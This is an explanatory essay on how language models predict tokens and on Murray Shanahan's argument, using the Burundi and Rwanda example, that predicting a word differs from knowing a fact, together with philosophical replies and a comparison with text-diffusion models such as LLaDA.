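# Next-token prediction and whether language models know facts

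## How a language model continues a text

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each way a piece of text could continue. The large language models inside products such as ChatGPT and Claude do this with a neural network. Developers adjust the network's numerical settings, called weights, using enormous quantities of writing. The idea is older than these networks, and *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) traces it to the mathematician Andrei Markov, who modelled language as a chain of dependent symbols, and to Claude Shannon, who in 1948 proposed predicting each character from a look-up table of what tends to follow the characters before it.

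Language models now answer factual questions, often correctly, but people disagree about whether they know the answers. Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London made the best-known argument that they don't in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He argued that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. A proposition is the true or false claim that a statement expresses, so the English sentence about Burundi and its French translation express the same proposition. Propositional knowledge is knowing that something is the case, as opposed to knowing how to do something. Shanahan's argument depends on a description of what the program does.

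### Tokens and their probabilities

A language model reads and produces text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts the text into tokens by fixed rules before the network receives it. It gives frequent strings of characters their own tokens and splits other words into several. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (Pimentel and Meister, 2024) gives the example of "probability", which a tokeniser might cut into "prob" and "ability". A model's vocabulary is the list of all its tokens. The small model in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), with about 1.5 billion weights, has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens.

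Given some text, the network computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total, so the probabilities are all positive and sum to 1. The output is the next-token distribution, written P(next token | text so far), where the bar means "given". Wrong continuations also differ in probability. In a geography example from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), a model should give "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" an even smaller one.

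The probabilities in this example are invented, and so is the split of "Burundi" into two tokens. Suppose that after "The country to the south of Rwanda is", the network gives the token "Bur" a probability of 0.92. All the other tokens in the vocabulary share the remaining 0.08, including "called" and the first piece of "Tanzania". With "Bur" added to the text, the network runs again and gives "undi" a probability of 0.99. The probability of "Burundi" is the product, 0.92 × 0.99 ≈ 0.911.

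That multiplication is an instance of the chain rule of probability, which holds for a text of any length:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ is the first token, x₂ the second, and so on. A program that gives probabilities only for the next token therefore determines a probability for every possible sentence, paragraph and book.

The probability of a word's tokens can differ from the probability of the word itself. Many tokenisers, including those of the GPT family, mark where a word begins but not where it ends, so 0.911 also covers texts in which the letters continue into "Burundian". Pimentel and Meister derived a correction that accounts for the probability that a new word starts at that point, and showed that many linguistic studies had omitted it. When they redid two earlier analyses with the correction, the measurements changed by statistically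 significant amounts, but the conclusions did not change. The Rwanda example also omits this correction.

### The training penalty

The weights start out useless, and pretraining, the first stage of training, makes them useful by having the network predict existing text. According to *Large Language Models* (2025), developers typically use between 100 billion and 100 trillion tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer at each position is the token that comes next.

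The network is trained to minimize the cross-entropy loss. At each position, this loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. The probabilities of the other tokens do not appear in the formula, but they affect the loss indirectly because all the probabilities must sum to 1. The loss is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the correct token has a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

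| Prediction (invented figures) | Probability | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|
| "Bur" | 0.92 | 0.083 |
| "undi", after "Bur" | 0.99 | 0.010 |
| "Burundi" as a whole | 0.911 | 0.093 |
| "Burundi" as a whole, from a worse model | 0.25 | 1.386 |

Logarithms turn products into sums, so the losses on the two tokens add up to the loss on the word. During training, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates whether a small increase in each of the network's weights would raise or lower the loss. The training program then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. After one such step, the worse model might give "Burundi" a probability of 0.27 instead of 0.25, for a loss of 1.309 nats. The program repeats this across the whole body of text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, note that the network receives the true preceding text at each new position,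 even if it predicted something else, so its mistakes do not accumulate during training.

Because the losses on single tokens add up, lowering them is equivalent to raising the probability of whole documents. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, note that this equivalence holds only if one ignores computation. Their example is a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A program that plans the whole sentence can pick two primes first and multiply them, but a model that has to continue from the given number must factor it, and for large enough numbers it will fail.

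*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) works with the frequency at which each token follows a given string in the training data. The loss pushes the network towards these frequencies. Suppose the Rwanda sentence occurs ten times in the data, nine times with "Burundi" and once, by mistake, with "Tanzania", and that each name is a single token. A model that gives the two names probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.325 nats over the ten cases. A model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has an average loss of 0.470 nats, because its loss on the "Tanzania" sentence is 4.6 nats. On these ten sentences, the loss is lower for the model that matches the frequencies, including the mistake, because the formula doesn't take into account which country is correct.

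Most long passages occur in the training data once or never, so for them these frequencies are trivial or do not exist. The trained network still produces a distribution for such passages, using weights that training adjusted on other text, so it is not a table of frequencies.

### Writing one token at a time

The network produces only probabilities for the next token. To generate text, another program picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the network on the longer text. Repeating this loop, which the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes, is enough to generate an essay.

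Picking the token is called sampling. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which makes the output repeatable but dull over longer stretches. Random sampling draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so it occasionally picks an odd, unlikely one. Most systems use something in between, usually controlled by temperature, a number by which the program divides all the scores before the softmax. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the text is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary has only four words. The word "all" has a probability of 0.44 at temperature 1, 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and 0.95 at temperature 0.1. At temperature 100, all four words have a probability of about 0.25.

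With the invented Rwanda figures, random sampling at temperature 1 would start the continuation with something other than "Bur" in about 8 runs out of 100. Some of those runs would still name the right country ("called Burundi") and others would name the wrong one, even though the network and its distribution were the same every time. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, therefore distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the samples a user gets. A single answer, right or wrong, is weak evidence about the distribution behind it.

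### Bare model, base model, deployed system

People say "the model" for several different things, and claims about what "the model" knows can change with the thing they have in mind.

The bare model is the trained network alone, which turns a sequence of tokens into probabilities for the next one. Shanahan calls it the "bare-bones LLM" and includes only the architecture and the trained weights, not the sampling program. A base model is a bare model that has had only pretraining. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) use the term the same way in *The Persona Selection Model*. A deployed system is a bare model together with what surrounds it in use. Among these surroundings, Lin lists hidden instructions, a user interface, safety filters, search and other tools, and external memory. The weights stay fixed during use, so a chat product that remembers a user's name from last week has stored it outside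 the network.

The bare model inside most deployed systems is no longer a base model. People can easily confuse the two because the same company name often refers to the base model, the bare model and the whole system.

### Getting answers out of a text-continuer

A base model continues any text it is given, including a question. In early 2022, Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave an example to a reporter for Axios' *An AI to follow instructions*. When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, the company's GPT-3 model might go on to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as if the request were one line on a web page with similar lines after it.

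Shanahan shows how a suitable text avoids this problem. A question followed directly by its answer may not be a very likely sequence of words, but plays and film scripts are full of exchanges in which a name and a colon introduce each line. So the developers of his imaginary question-answering system, BOT, put a script in front of whatever the user types. The script announces a conversation between User, a human, and BOT, "a clever and knowledgeable AI agent". It then gives two sample exchanges, in which BOT correctly says what 2+2 is and where Einstein was born. When a user named Alice asks which country is south of Rwanda, the system adds her question to the script as User's next line and ends the text with the label "BOT:". Alice never sees the script, but the bare model receives the whole text, and a likely continuation is "Burundi is south of Rwanda".

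The network uses the same weights and does the same computation in the Moon landing and Burundi examples, and only the input text differs. Marks and colleagues confirm that a base model set up with a dialogue of this kind already works as a rudimentary assistant. They cite a 2021 version whose script contained fourteen sample conversations.

Current systems use a more formal script. In the format that OpenAI publishes for its gpt-oss models, each message still opens with a plain-text label naming its source, such as "user" or "assistant". Special tokens replace the colons and line breaks, marking where the message starts, where its content begins, and where it ends. Another special token marks the end of a reply, and the software stops sampling when the model produces it. If the model produces a request for a weather report, the software fetches the report and inserts it into the same sequence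 as a message from the tool, and the model continues from there. An encyclopedia entry on Burundi would reach the network in the same way, as more text before the next token.

A script alone gives a fairly unreliable assistant, so developers train the model further, usually in several stages, which together are called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict example answers, with the same cross-entropy loss as before. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the training makes the preferred kind more probable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a newer stage, the model makes many attempts at a problem, and the training reinforces those that pass a check, such as matching the known answer to a sum. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes three stages of base-model training, followed by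 fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, in that order.

In OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), human raters preferred the answers of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI said that post-training used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining, and suggested that it mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. Lin points out that post-training changes the same weights that hold what the network learned in pretraining, rather than adding a filter to an unchanged predictor. The output is still a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After preference training or reinforcement learning, though, those probabilities are no longer simply estimates of how existing text continues, so "next-token predictor" is a less exact description of the post-trained model than of the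 base model.

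## The argument that predicting "Burundi" is not knowing where Burundi is

Shanahan circulated his paper in December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and *Communications of the ACM* published a revised version in February 2024. He worried that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" lead people to expect human abilities from systems that work very differently from humans. He recommended that people keep reminding themselves how the systems work. In the revised version, he adds that people may overestimate a system where it falls short of human performance and underestimate it where it does better.

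### Armstrong, Frodo and the little star

Shanahan argues that someone who gives a bare model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is "in an important sense" asking which words most probably come next, given the statistics of a huge public body of human writing, rather than asking about history. The model responds with "Neil Armstrong". He says the same of "Twinkle twinkle", which a model continues with "little star", and of "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to", which it continues with "the Shire".

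For a human reader, these completions relate to truth in different ways. Armstrong was a real man, and the sentence about him is true because of a physical event. Frodo is a character in Tolkien's novels, so the sentence about him is correct only within the story. The little star is barely even a fictional object, and the only fact at issue is that the words occur in a rhyme. Shanahan says these distinctions are "invisible at the level of what the LLM actually does", which is to produce likely sequences of words.

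Shanahan is right about the output, because nothing in the next-token distribution marks a token as history, fiction or verse. But the format of the output doesn't reveal how the network produced it. The prompts are therefore no evidence that the network works the same way internally for history and fiction, which is another way to read Shanahan's claim.

### Alice asks Bob and BOT

In Shanahan's story, Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it is Burundi. Because Bob is often wrong about such things, she also asks BOT, an imaginary question-answering system, and gets the same answer. Alice might now reasonably say that Bob and BOT both knew. Shanahan asks whether "know" means the same thing in both cases.

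Shanahan doesn't object to the remark itself. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. People often take this stance towards machines, saying that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed or that a phone thinks it is in the car park. This is a useful shorthand for processes whose details they don't know or care about, and it is harmless because nobody goes on to talk to the watch as if it could understand. Shanahan thinks the shorthand is riskier with language models, because people are more tempted to take it literally. One of his examples is that a model can do better on reasoning tasks if the user tells it to "think step by step".

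Bob's answer depends on an understanding of Alice that BOT lacks. He knows that she is a person, that she will hear his answer and that it will affect what she believes. After many years together, he also has some idea of what she already knows. His reply therefore has what Shanahan calls communicative intent, here the intention to tell Alice a fact she wants to know. Shanahan denies that BOT has any such intent. He also thinks the intentional stance doesn't justify saying, even as shorthand, that BOT knows a person is asking.

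Bob can also find out whether a sentence is true by going to look, consulting a book or Wikipedia, asking an expert, thinking the matter through or arguing about it with friends. Shanahan says all of this relies on agreed criteria outside Bob that he and others can use to assess what he says.

### The argument in steps

Shanahan doesn't number his premises, and he treats communicative intent separately from knowledge and belief. His argument about knowledge runs roughly as follows:

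1. A bare model only models which words are likely to follow which.
2. Knowing that a word is likely to follow is not the same as knowing the fact that the completed sentence states.
3. Knowing or believing something requires a capacity to tell truth from falsehood by criteria outside the text, and a bare model lacks this capacity.
4. So a bare model does not "really" know that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

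In step 2, Shanahan says only that someone could perhaps argue that a model knows which words typically follow others. Even if it does, he writes, confusing this with knowing where Burundi is would be "a profound category mistake". A category mistake is treating something as the wrong kind of thing, as when someone asks how much Tuesday weighs. Shanahan returns to the nursery rhyme to support his claim. He argues that knowing that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" can't be the same as knowing that twinkle twinkle little, because there is no such knowledge.

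### Whether the conclusion follows

Step 2 is true because a person can know where Burundi is without expecting its name at the end of the sentence, and vice versa. A geography teacher in London might expect the name because she knows where the country is. A farmer near the border who speaks no English could know where Burundi is but have no expectations about English sentences. A copyist who can't read the Latin alphabet, but has copied the sentence hundreds of times, could expect the shape "Burundi" after the other shapes without any idea that they concern countries.

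But the teacher can predict the word and also knows the fact. So we can't conclude that someone doesn't know the fact just because they can predict the word. A bare model might resemble either the copyist or the teacher in this respect, and we can't tell which from step 2. The conclusion therefore has to rest on steps 1 and 3.

Knowing which word comes next is not always knowing a fact about the world. The word after "Twinkle, twinkle, little" is predictable, but there is no matching fact to know because those words don't state anything. "The country to the south of Rwanda is Burundi" does state something true, so it at least makes sense to ask whether a system that completes the sentence knows it.

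A predictor also needs only one fixed string to complete the rhyme, but to predict "Burundi" wherever it belongs, it has to handle quiz questions, travel routes out of Kigali and sentences that nobody has written before. Some record of where the countries lie would help with all of these. Whether training produces such a record is an empirical question, and a comparison with words that state nothing can't settle it.

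Frodo is a harder case for anyone who wants to infer knowledge from good predictions. The sentence about him can be as probable as the one about Armstrong, so a high probability doesn't guarantee that a statement is true of the real world. One could object that a chatbot will readily explain that Frodo is fictional and Armstrong isn't. Shanahan could describe that explanation, too, as a likely sequence of words, but he could say this about any answer, so the description alone isn't evidence that the system lacks knowledge. Bob's answer can likewise be described as a series of movements of his tongue and lips, and this is no reason to doubt that he knew.

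The argument depends on what "only" means in step 1. If it covers everything that happens in the network, including what information the network stores and uses, then steps 1 and 2 are enough for the conclusion, but anyone who asserts step 1 has already assumed that the model has no knowledge of countries. If "only" describes just the task and the output, step 1 is much easier to accept, at least for base models (Shanahan extends it to post-trained ones, which he regards as slightly skewed models of the same word distribution). But step 1 then leaves open how the network does the task, so the conclusion doesn't follow without step 3.

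Bob can meet the requirement in step 3 even though he presumably learned about Burundi from a map or a teacher and never surveyed the border. In the 2024 version, Shanahan explains that his point is about what a system needs before anyone can ascribe any beliefs to it, and "does not concern any specific belief". A central requirement is the ability to update beliefs in the light of evidence from the world that people share, which Bob has whether or not he ever uses it on Burundi. The bare model receives only tokens, and its weights stay fixed during use. Shanahan is willing to say that it "encodes" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but not that it knows anything.

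Most of what Shanahan writes about outside criteria is about belief, though, while step 4 is about knowledge. To connect them, he needs a further premise, that nothing can know a fact without believing it. Many philosophers would accept that premise, but Shanahan doesn't argue for it, and he says he isn't advocating any particular account of belief.

Bob is also a slightly odd standard for knowledge. He is often wrong about geography and says only that he *thinks* it's Burundi, so a strict examiner might call his answer a lucky guess. If Bob does know despite his poor record, BOT's occasional errors don't rule out knowledge either. Shanahan distinguishes the two by Bob's ability to check his answer.

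### Why he treats a chatbot differently

Shortly after the Burundi sentence, Shanahan turns from the bare model to the whole dialogue system. He writes that the idea that the whole system has beliefs makes sense and involves "no category error". This implies that ascribing beliefs to the bare model is a category error. The nursery rhyme doesn't support that claim, which is about what sort of thing a bare model is. The Burundi sentence is about a different mistake, confusing a fact about words with a fact about countries.

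In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) finds it misleading to talk about a bare model's beliefs, because he thinks belief is tied to behaviour and a bare model doesn't do anything until somebody builds it into a larger system. A chatbot, however, takes turns with a user, so the system as a whole behaves in some way and people can sensibly ask whether it has beliefs.

Shanahan's answer for a simple chatbot like BOT is still no. BOT is the right sort of thing to have beliefs, but it lacks what it would need. It is a bit like a newborn baby, which can't read. We can sensibly ask what the baby would need in order to read, but not what a brick would need. In his original paper, Shanahan says that BOT can't use the words "true" and "false" in all the ways that people do, because it doesn't inhabit their world. In the 2024 version, he adds that saying BOT "really" had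 beliefs would imply "a form of answerability to external reality", which he thinks a system can't get merely by exchanging text with a user.

Shanahan gives an example in the note of clarification. Someone points at a pot across the room and asks whether it is full of water. A person can walk over and look inside, but a simple chatbot can't. Shanahan thinks the word "belief" was originally used in situations like this, where people find something out by engaging with the world and then adjust what they say and do. He thinks the word needs less caution as developers add abilities such as search, vision and control of a robot. According to the 2024 version, the word is "a little less misleading" even for a system that only consults outside sources. A chat product that searches the web is less simple than BOT, so his "no" doesn't apply to it unchanged.

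### What Shanahan says he meant

Many readers took the argument to be reductionist, meaning that a language model is nothing more than a token predictor. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, attribute this view to Shanahan. They quote his statements that many tasks that demand intelligence "can be reduced to next-token prediction" and that next-token prediction is, as "an engineering fact", what a model does. They object that the view leaves too much unexplained and affects what people expect from these systems. They write that if everyone were convinced that a model is just a token predictor, it would be hard to see how it could pose an existential threat or bear any blame for biased outputs.

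Shanahan rejects this reading in his note, where he refers to their paper. He regrets the phrase "reduced to" and says "cast as" would have been better. He dislikes claims that X *is* or *is not* Y when "is" is meant metaphysically. Following the later work of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, he prefers to ask how people use words, or how they should. When he writes that language models don't literally have beliefs, he means roughly that the word "belief" isn't always appropriate for what a model says, even if it would be appropriate for a human who said the same thing.

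Shanahan had explained his use of "really" before the criticism, in a footnote to the original paper. He was asking whether people would still want to use a word for something after learning more about the thing's nature, and wasn't assuming a metaphysical fact of the matter. In the *Large Language Models* section of an overview of his work on his website, he again denies being a reductionist. He calls it "perfectly natural" to say that ChatGPT knows the population of every European city, and says that basic chatbots' inability to find things out by interacting with the world "isn't an inherent limitation".

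On this reading, the steps are more modest. Step 1 is a reminder of how the program works, and step 2 is a warning against a particular confusion. Step 3 is a description of what listeners assume when they hear that someone believes something, for example that the person could check and might change their mind. Step 4 is advice not to say, without qualification, that a bare model knows or believes things.

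The advice is sensible. If Alice hears that BOT knows where Burundi is, she may assume that BOT could look at a map if challenged, which a system as simple as BOT can't do. But advice about words is not evidence of what information the network holds or how the network uses it. Anyone who cites the Burundi sentence as proof that language models contain no knowledge of geography relies on a reading that Shanahan rejects.

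Advice about which words to use also has to leave people with the right expectations. If Alice were told "BOT doesn't know where Burundi is", she would expect BOT to get the answer wrong. It would be clearer to tell her that BOT usually names the right country but has no way of checking, and this doesn't require settling whether BOT knows.

The advice is also better supported for "belief" than for "knowledge". Shanahan's note is almost entirely about belief, and he writes there that it "seems reasonable to allude to the knowledge encoded in a bare-bones LLM". Although his best-known sentence is about knowing, he has turned out to be less strict about "knowledge" than about "belief".

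Part of the original paper does not fit the later reading. Shanahan also wrote that the internal mechanisms of a bare model, "whatever they are", cannot in themselves be sensitive to whether the word sequences it predicts are true. This is a claim about how networks work, so its truth doesn't depend on how people choose to talk.

### How others have taken up the Burundi sentence

Some philosophers go further than Shanahan and argue that even if a language model had beliefs, they would not be about the world. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that because developers train models to predict tokens "from start to finish", any implicit beliefs a model had would be about statistical correlations between tokens in its training data. In Shanahan's example, the model could have beliefs about the word "Burundi" but none about the country.

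*How LLMs Might Think* (2026) describes a related argument that Stoljar and Zhang made in 2024. The argument relies on the difference between using a word and mentioning it. "Burundi is south of Rwanda" uses the name to talk about a country, while "'Burundi' has seven letters" mentions the name to talk about the word itself. Stoljar and Zhang think that a model's premises would always be about patterns of tokens, so if it drew conclusions about the world from them, it would constantly confuse use and mention. They argue that if something never responds correctly to its evidence, we should conclude that it isn't a thinker at all rather than a completely irrational one. They concede that the model's conclusions might also be about words, in which case its inferences could be correct, but only about tokens.

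Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that Shanahan's remark that all a bare model does is sequence prediction rests on a mistake, because he infers how a system achieves its goal from what the goal is. Humans are partly the products of a process that maximizes genetic fitness, not truth, yet they track the truth in some domains some of the time. Similarly, a network could track which statements are true as a means of predicting text. This seems to be a good objection to *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* too. Training rewards the network for giving the right token a high probability, but this doesn't determine what the network's internal states are about.

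The objection removes a reason to deny that models have beliefs, but gives no reason to think they do. Herrmann and Levinstein call truth-tracking a "live hypothesis" and say they are entirely open to finding that models have nothing like beliefs. Their reply also leaves much of step 3 unrefuted, since a network could label statements internally as true or false and use those labels to choose its words without being able to check any label against the world.

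In a chapter first published with three colleagues in 2023, Van Dijk (2025, *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*) discusses the argument using a different example, "The capital city of the Netherlands is", and objects that Shanahan's description overlooks the complex ways in which models represent text. A model may, for instance, parse the sentence so that "of the Netherlands" tells it which capital city is meant, and its internal representations of "Amsterdam" and "the Netherlands" are probably related. Van Dijk cautions that a model need not represent this sentence that way. The chapter also overstates the argument by presenting it as a ban on talking about a model's "topographical knowledge", since Shanahan allows people to say that a model encodes knowledge.

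Van Dijk and Shanahan are closer than this criticism suggests, since Van Dijk also draws on Dennett. On this view, people attribute understanding to each other because it lets them predict behaviour without describing the underlying biology, and they might reasonably come to do the same with language models. They still disagree about whether real understanding is anything more than this. Van Dijk thinks that "real" understanding consists of such attributions, whereas Shanahan accepts them as useful shorthand but reserves a fuller sense of "believe" for creatures and systems that can find things out for themselves.

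In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue for the opposite default to Shanahan's. They think the everyday habit of ascribing mental states gives people a defeasible reason to ascribe knowledge and beliefs to chatbots, one that holds unless there is a better reason against it. They recommend more caution about consciousness. In support, they quote the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who argues that lifelong pen-pals could infer that each other had a mind without ever seeing each other, so it would be arbitrary to deny that a machine that could correspond in the same way had a mind just because it was a machine.

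Shanahan also appeals to everyday habits, but his example is the pot of water, and the two examples point to different conclusions. A human pen-pal who got a letter asking about the pot could go into the kitchen, look, and write back, and the other person assumes this without ever testing it. If everyday talk of belief depends on that assumption, a lifetime of good letters is evidence that the writer can go and look, but that evidence no longer counts once we learn the writer is a simple chatbot. If sensible, well-informed replies are enough, however, Alice was right to say that BOT knew, and anyone who disagrees needs to give a reason.

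## What the phrase "next-token predictor" does and does not describe

People who call a language model "just a next-token predictor" can mean four things. The phrase can describe the training objective, which in pretraining is to predict the next token of existing text. It can describe the form of the output, which is a probability for every token that could come next. It can also describe the system's purpose, or its mechanism, meaning what the network computes between receiving "The country to the south of Rwanda is" and giving a high probability to "Bur", the start of "Burundi".

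Nobody disputes that the phrase accurately describes a base model's objective and output. What the function is depends partly on what one thinks functions are, and researchers can discover the model's mechanism only by investigating the network. Shanahan's premise is that a bare model only models which words are likely to follow which. That counts against the model having knowledge only if it applies to the mechanism, so it matters whether one can infer the mechanism from the objective, the output or the function.

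### Alice as a next-token predictor

Suppose Bob later texts Alice to ask which country is south of Rwanda. She replies "Burundi" with probability 0.6, "Burundi, I think" with probability 0.2, "Tanzania" with probability 0.1 and "No idea" with probability 0.1. If each word, each comma and the end of the message count as tokens, her first token is "Burundi" with probability 0.8. After "Burundi", she ends the message with probability 0.75 and types a comma with probability 0.25. A program that samples from these next-token probabilities will reply with just "Burundi" with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, as often as Alice does. It will also give each of her other replies as often as she does.

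Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that any probability distribution over sequences can be written as a next-token predictor, by the chain rule. They present this as the most tempting defence of next-token prediction, because it means that the form of the output can't rule out planning or human-like use of language. The form can't establish them either. Alice's probabilities for the next word of a sentence about Africa depend on what she remembers about the continent, while those of a copyist who can't read depend on how often he has copied the sentence. Both have a next-token distribution, so having one doesn't show whether somebody knows any geography.

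Alice can be described as a next-token predictor, but a language model actually produces its text token by token. Alice may have the whole reply in mind before she starts, and she can delete a word. Critics of language models have emphasized this difference. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. But this calculation assumes that a model can't recover from a wrong token, and a model can correct itself by writing "Tanzania, or rather Burundi". Bachmann and Nagarajan add that the calculation assumes the network has already learned to predict each token well, in which case another program could check the text and backtrack after a mistake. Producing text token by token also doesn't determine how the network computes the probabilities.

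### Models that fill in blanks

Text-diffusion models are a useful test because they don't write from left to right. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained one from scratch, an 8-billion-weight model called LLaDA. For each training passage, the program picks a random number t between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability t. The network then predicts all the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. The loss is the cross-entropy on the hidden tokens, divided by t. In one pass over the Rwanda sentence, the program might hide "Burundi", and in another, "Rwanda" and "south".

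To answer a question, LLaDA starts with every token of the answer hidden and predicts them all at once. It keeps the predictions with the highest probability, hides the others again, and repeats until no tokens are hidden. "Burundi" could therefore be filled in before the words that precede it in the sentence.

LLaDA scored 65.9 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, after training on 2.3 trillion tokens. Meta's LLaMA3 8B, a left-to-right model of similar size, scored 65.4 after training on 15 trillion. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, LLaDA scored 49.8 and LLaMA3 scored 57.6. In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) trained a successor to LLaDA on 12 trillion tokens. The base model averaged 63.9 on eight tests, against 63.3 for Alibaba's left-to-right Qwen2.5 7B. After further training to follow instructions, it scored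 67.1 against Qwen2.5's 77.1. They think the gap is largely because Qwen2.5 also had reinforcement learning, and they caution that the two models are not fully matched.

Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) have since scaled diffusion models up to 100 billion weights in *LLaDA2.0*, and *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) describes a 30-billion-weight model that came close to a left-to-right model of the same size on several mathematics and coding tests without reinforcement learning. Diffusion models may need more computation to train. An early study estimated that they need 16 times as much as left-to-right models to predict text equally well, although *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) puts the figure substantially lower.

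LLaDA isn't a next-token predictor in its objective or in the way it produces text, because it fills in blanks instead. It would be odd if that difference alone meant that LLaDA might know where Burundi is and LLaMA3 can't. Shanahan could easily say that knowing "Burundi" is a likely filler for a gap is also different from knowing where Burundi is. His argument is about modelling the distribution of human text, and next-token prediction is only the usual way of doing this, so the argument applies to LLaDA too. The LLaDA paper likewise attributes a model's abilities to learning this distribution rather than to predicting from left to right.

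The order in which a model predicts tokens still has some effect on what it learns. Left-to-right models that have learned "A is B" tend to fail when the question runs from B to A, a problem Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) discuss in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*. Diffusion models have this problem much less.

### Wallpaper cleaner and water displacer

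In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski and colleagues begin by asking why people who want a hard-nosed description stop at tokens, when the network only does arithmetic and could be called "just a number cruncher". They reply that developers adjusted the numbers to make the network good at predicting tokens, which gives it that function. But a function can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy after children started playing with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds. WD-40 was made to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but there is little evidence that the company has reformulated it for that purpose, so Grzankowski and colleagues say it is still "just a water displacer".

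Some writers compare language models to Play-Doh, which was first sold as a wallpaper cleaner and later became a toy. Pretraining optimizes a network to predict the next token. Post-training then optimizes the same network for answering questions, giving advice and making jokes, so these become its functions too.

This argument doesn't apply to base models, which nobody has redeveloped. Shanahan's BOT is a bare model with a script in front of it. People use it to answer questions, as they use WD-40 on squeaky hinges, but by this argument it remains a next-token predictor. The argument also relies on the view that a thing's function depends on its design history, which Grzankowski and colleagues describe as one influential approach. Someone who thinks function depends on regular use would call WD-40 a lubricant and BOT a question-answerer. Neither view settles whether BOT knows anything, because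 a thing can have the function of conveying facts without knowing them. Atlases, for example, know nothing, although publishers design and revise them to show where countries are.

Their second argument is that the phrase leaves too much unexplained. They imagine one system that answers questions about baseball and another that gives baking advice. Both predict tokens, so prediction alone doesn't explain why the first is good at naming pitchers from the 1970s and bad at explaining how to whisk an egg.

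Grzankowski and colleagues compare the phrase to the gene's-eye view of evolution, the view that natural selection acts only on genes. Some genes spread by making extra copies of themselves within a genome, even when this disrupts how the genome functions. To understand these cases, they argue, biologists have to consider selection on whole genomes as well as on single genes. The philosopher David Hull distinguished replicators, such as genes, from interactors, such as organisms, which engage with their environment in ways that determine which replicators spread. In Grzankowski and colleagues' comparison, tokens are like genes, and sentences and paragraphs are like organisms. Next-token prediction describes how a model assembles a paragraph, but explaining why the paragraph makes sense also requires mentioning the relations among tokens that the network has learned. They therefore also call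 models "token network mapping devices".

A defender of the phrase can answer the baseball example by saying that each system predicts the kind of text it learned from. This explains which topics a system can handle, but not how it answers a new question correctly. The comparison with evolution is also looser than it seems. Grzankowski and colleagues support it by describing a simple learner that tries responses at random and repeats the successful ones, much as successful organisms become more common in a population. A network in pretraining doesn't try responses, because the loss compares its probabilities with a token already in the text.

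The bigger problem is that a network of associations among tokens is still about tokens, so Shanahan could accept this whole argument and keep denying that the model knows anything about countries.

### The job and the mechanism

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argued that the phrase confuses levels of optimization. Evolution optimized human genes for survival and reproduction, and those genes build a brain that, on his account, learns by predicting its next sensory input. In his analogy, AI companies correspond to evolution and next-token prediction to sensory prediction. What these learning processes produce is on a further level and needn't resemble them. A child may learn addition partly by predicting the teacher's next word after "three plus three is", but when she later adds two numbers, she isn't predicting the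 teacher's words or thinking about reproduction.

Alexander's example from inside a model is predicting where a line of text will break, which is literally a token-prediction task. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found that the network represents the relevant quantities as positions on spiral curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the curves. This is very different from looking up which tokens precede a line break in a frequency table.

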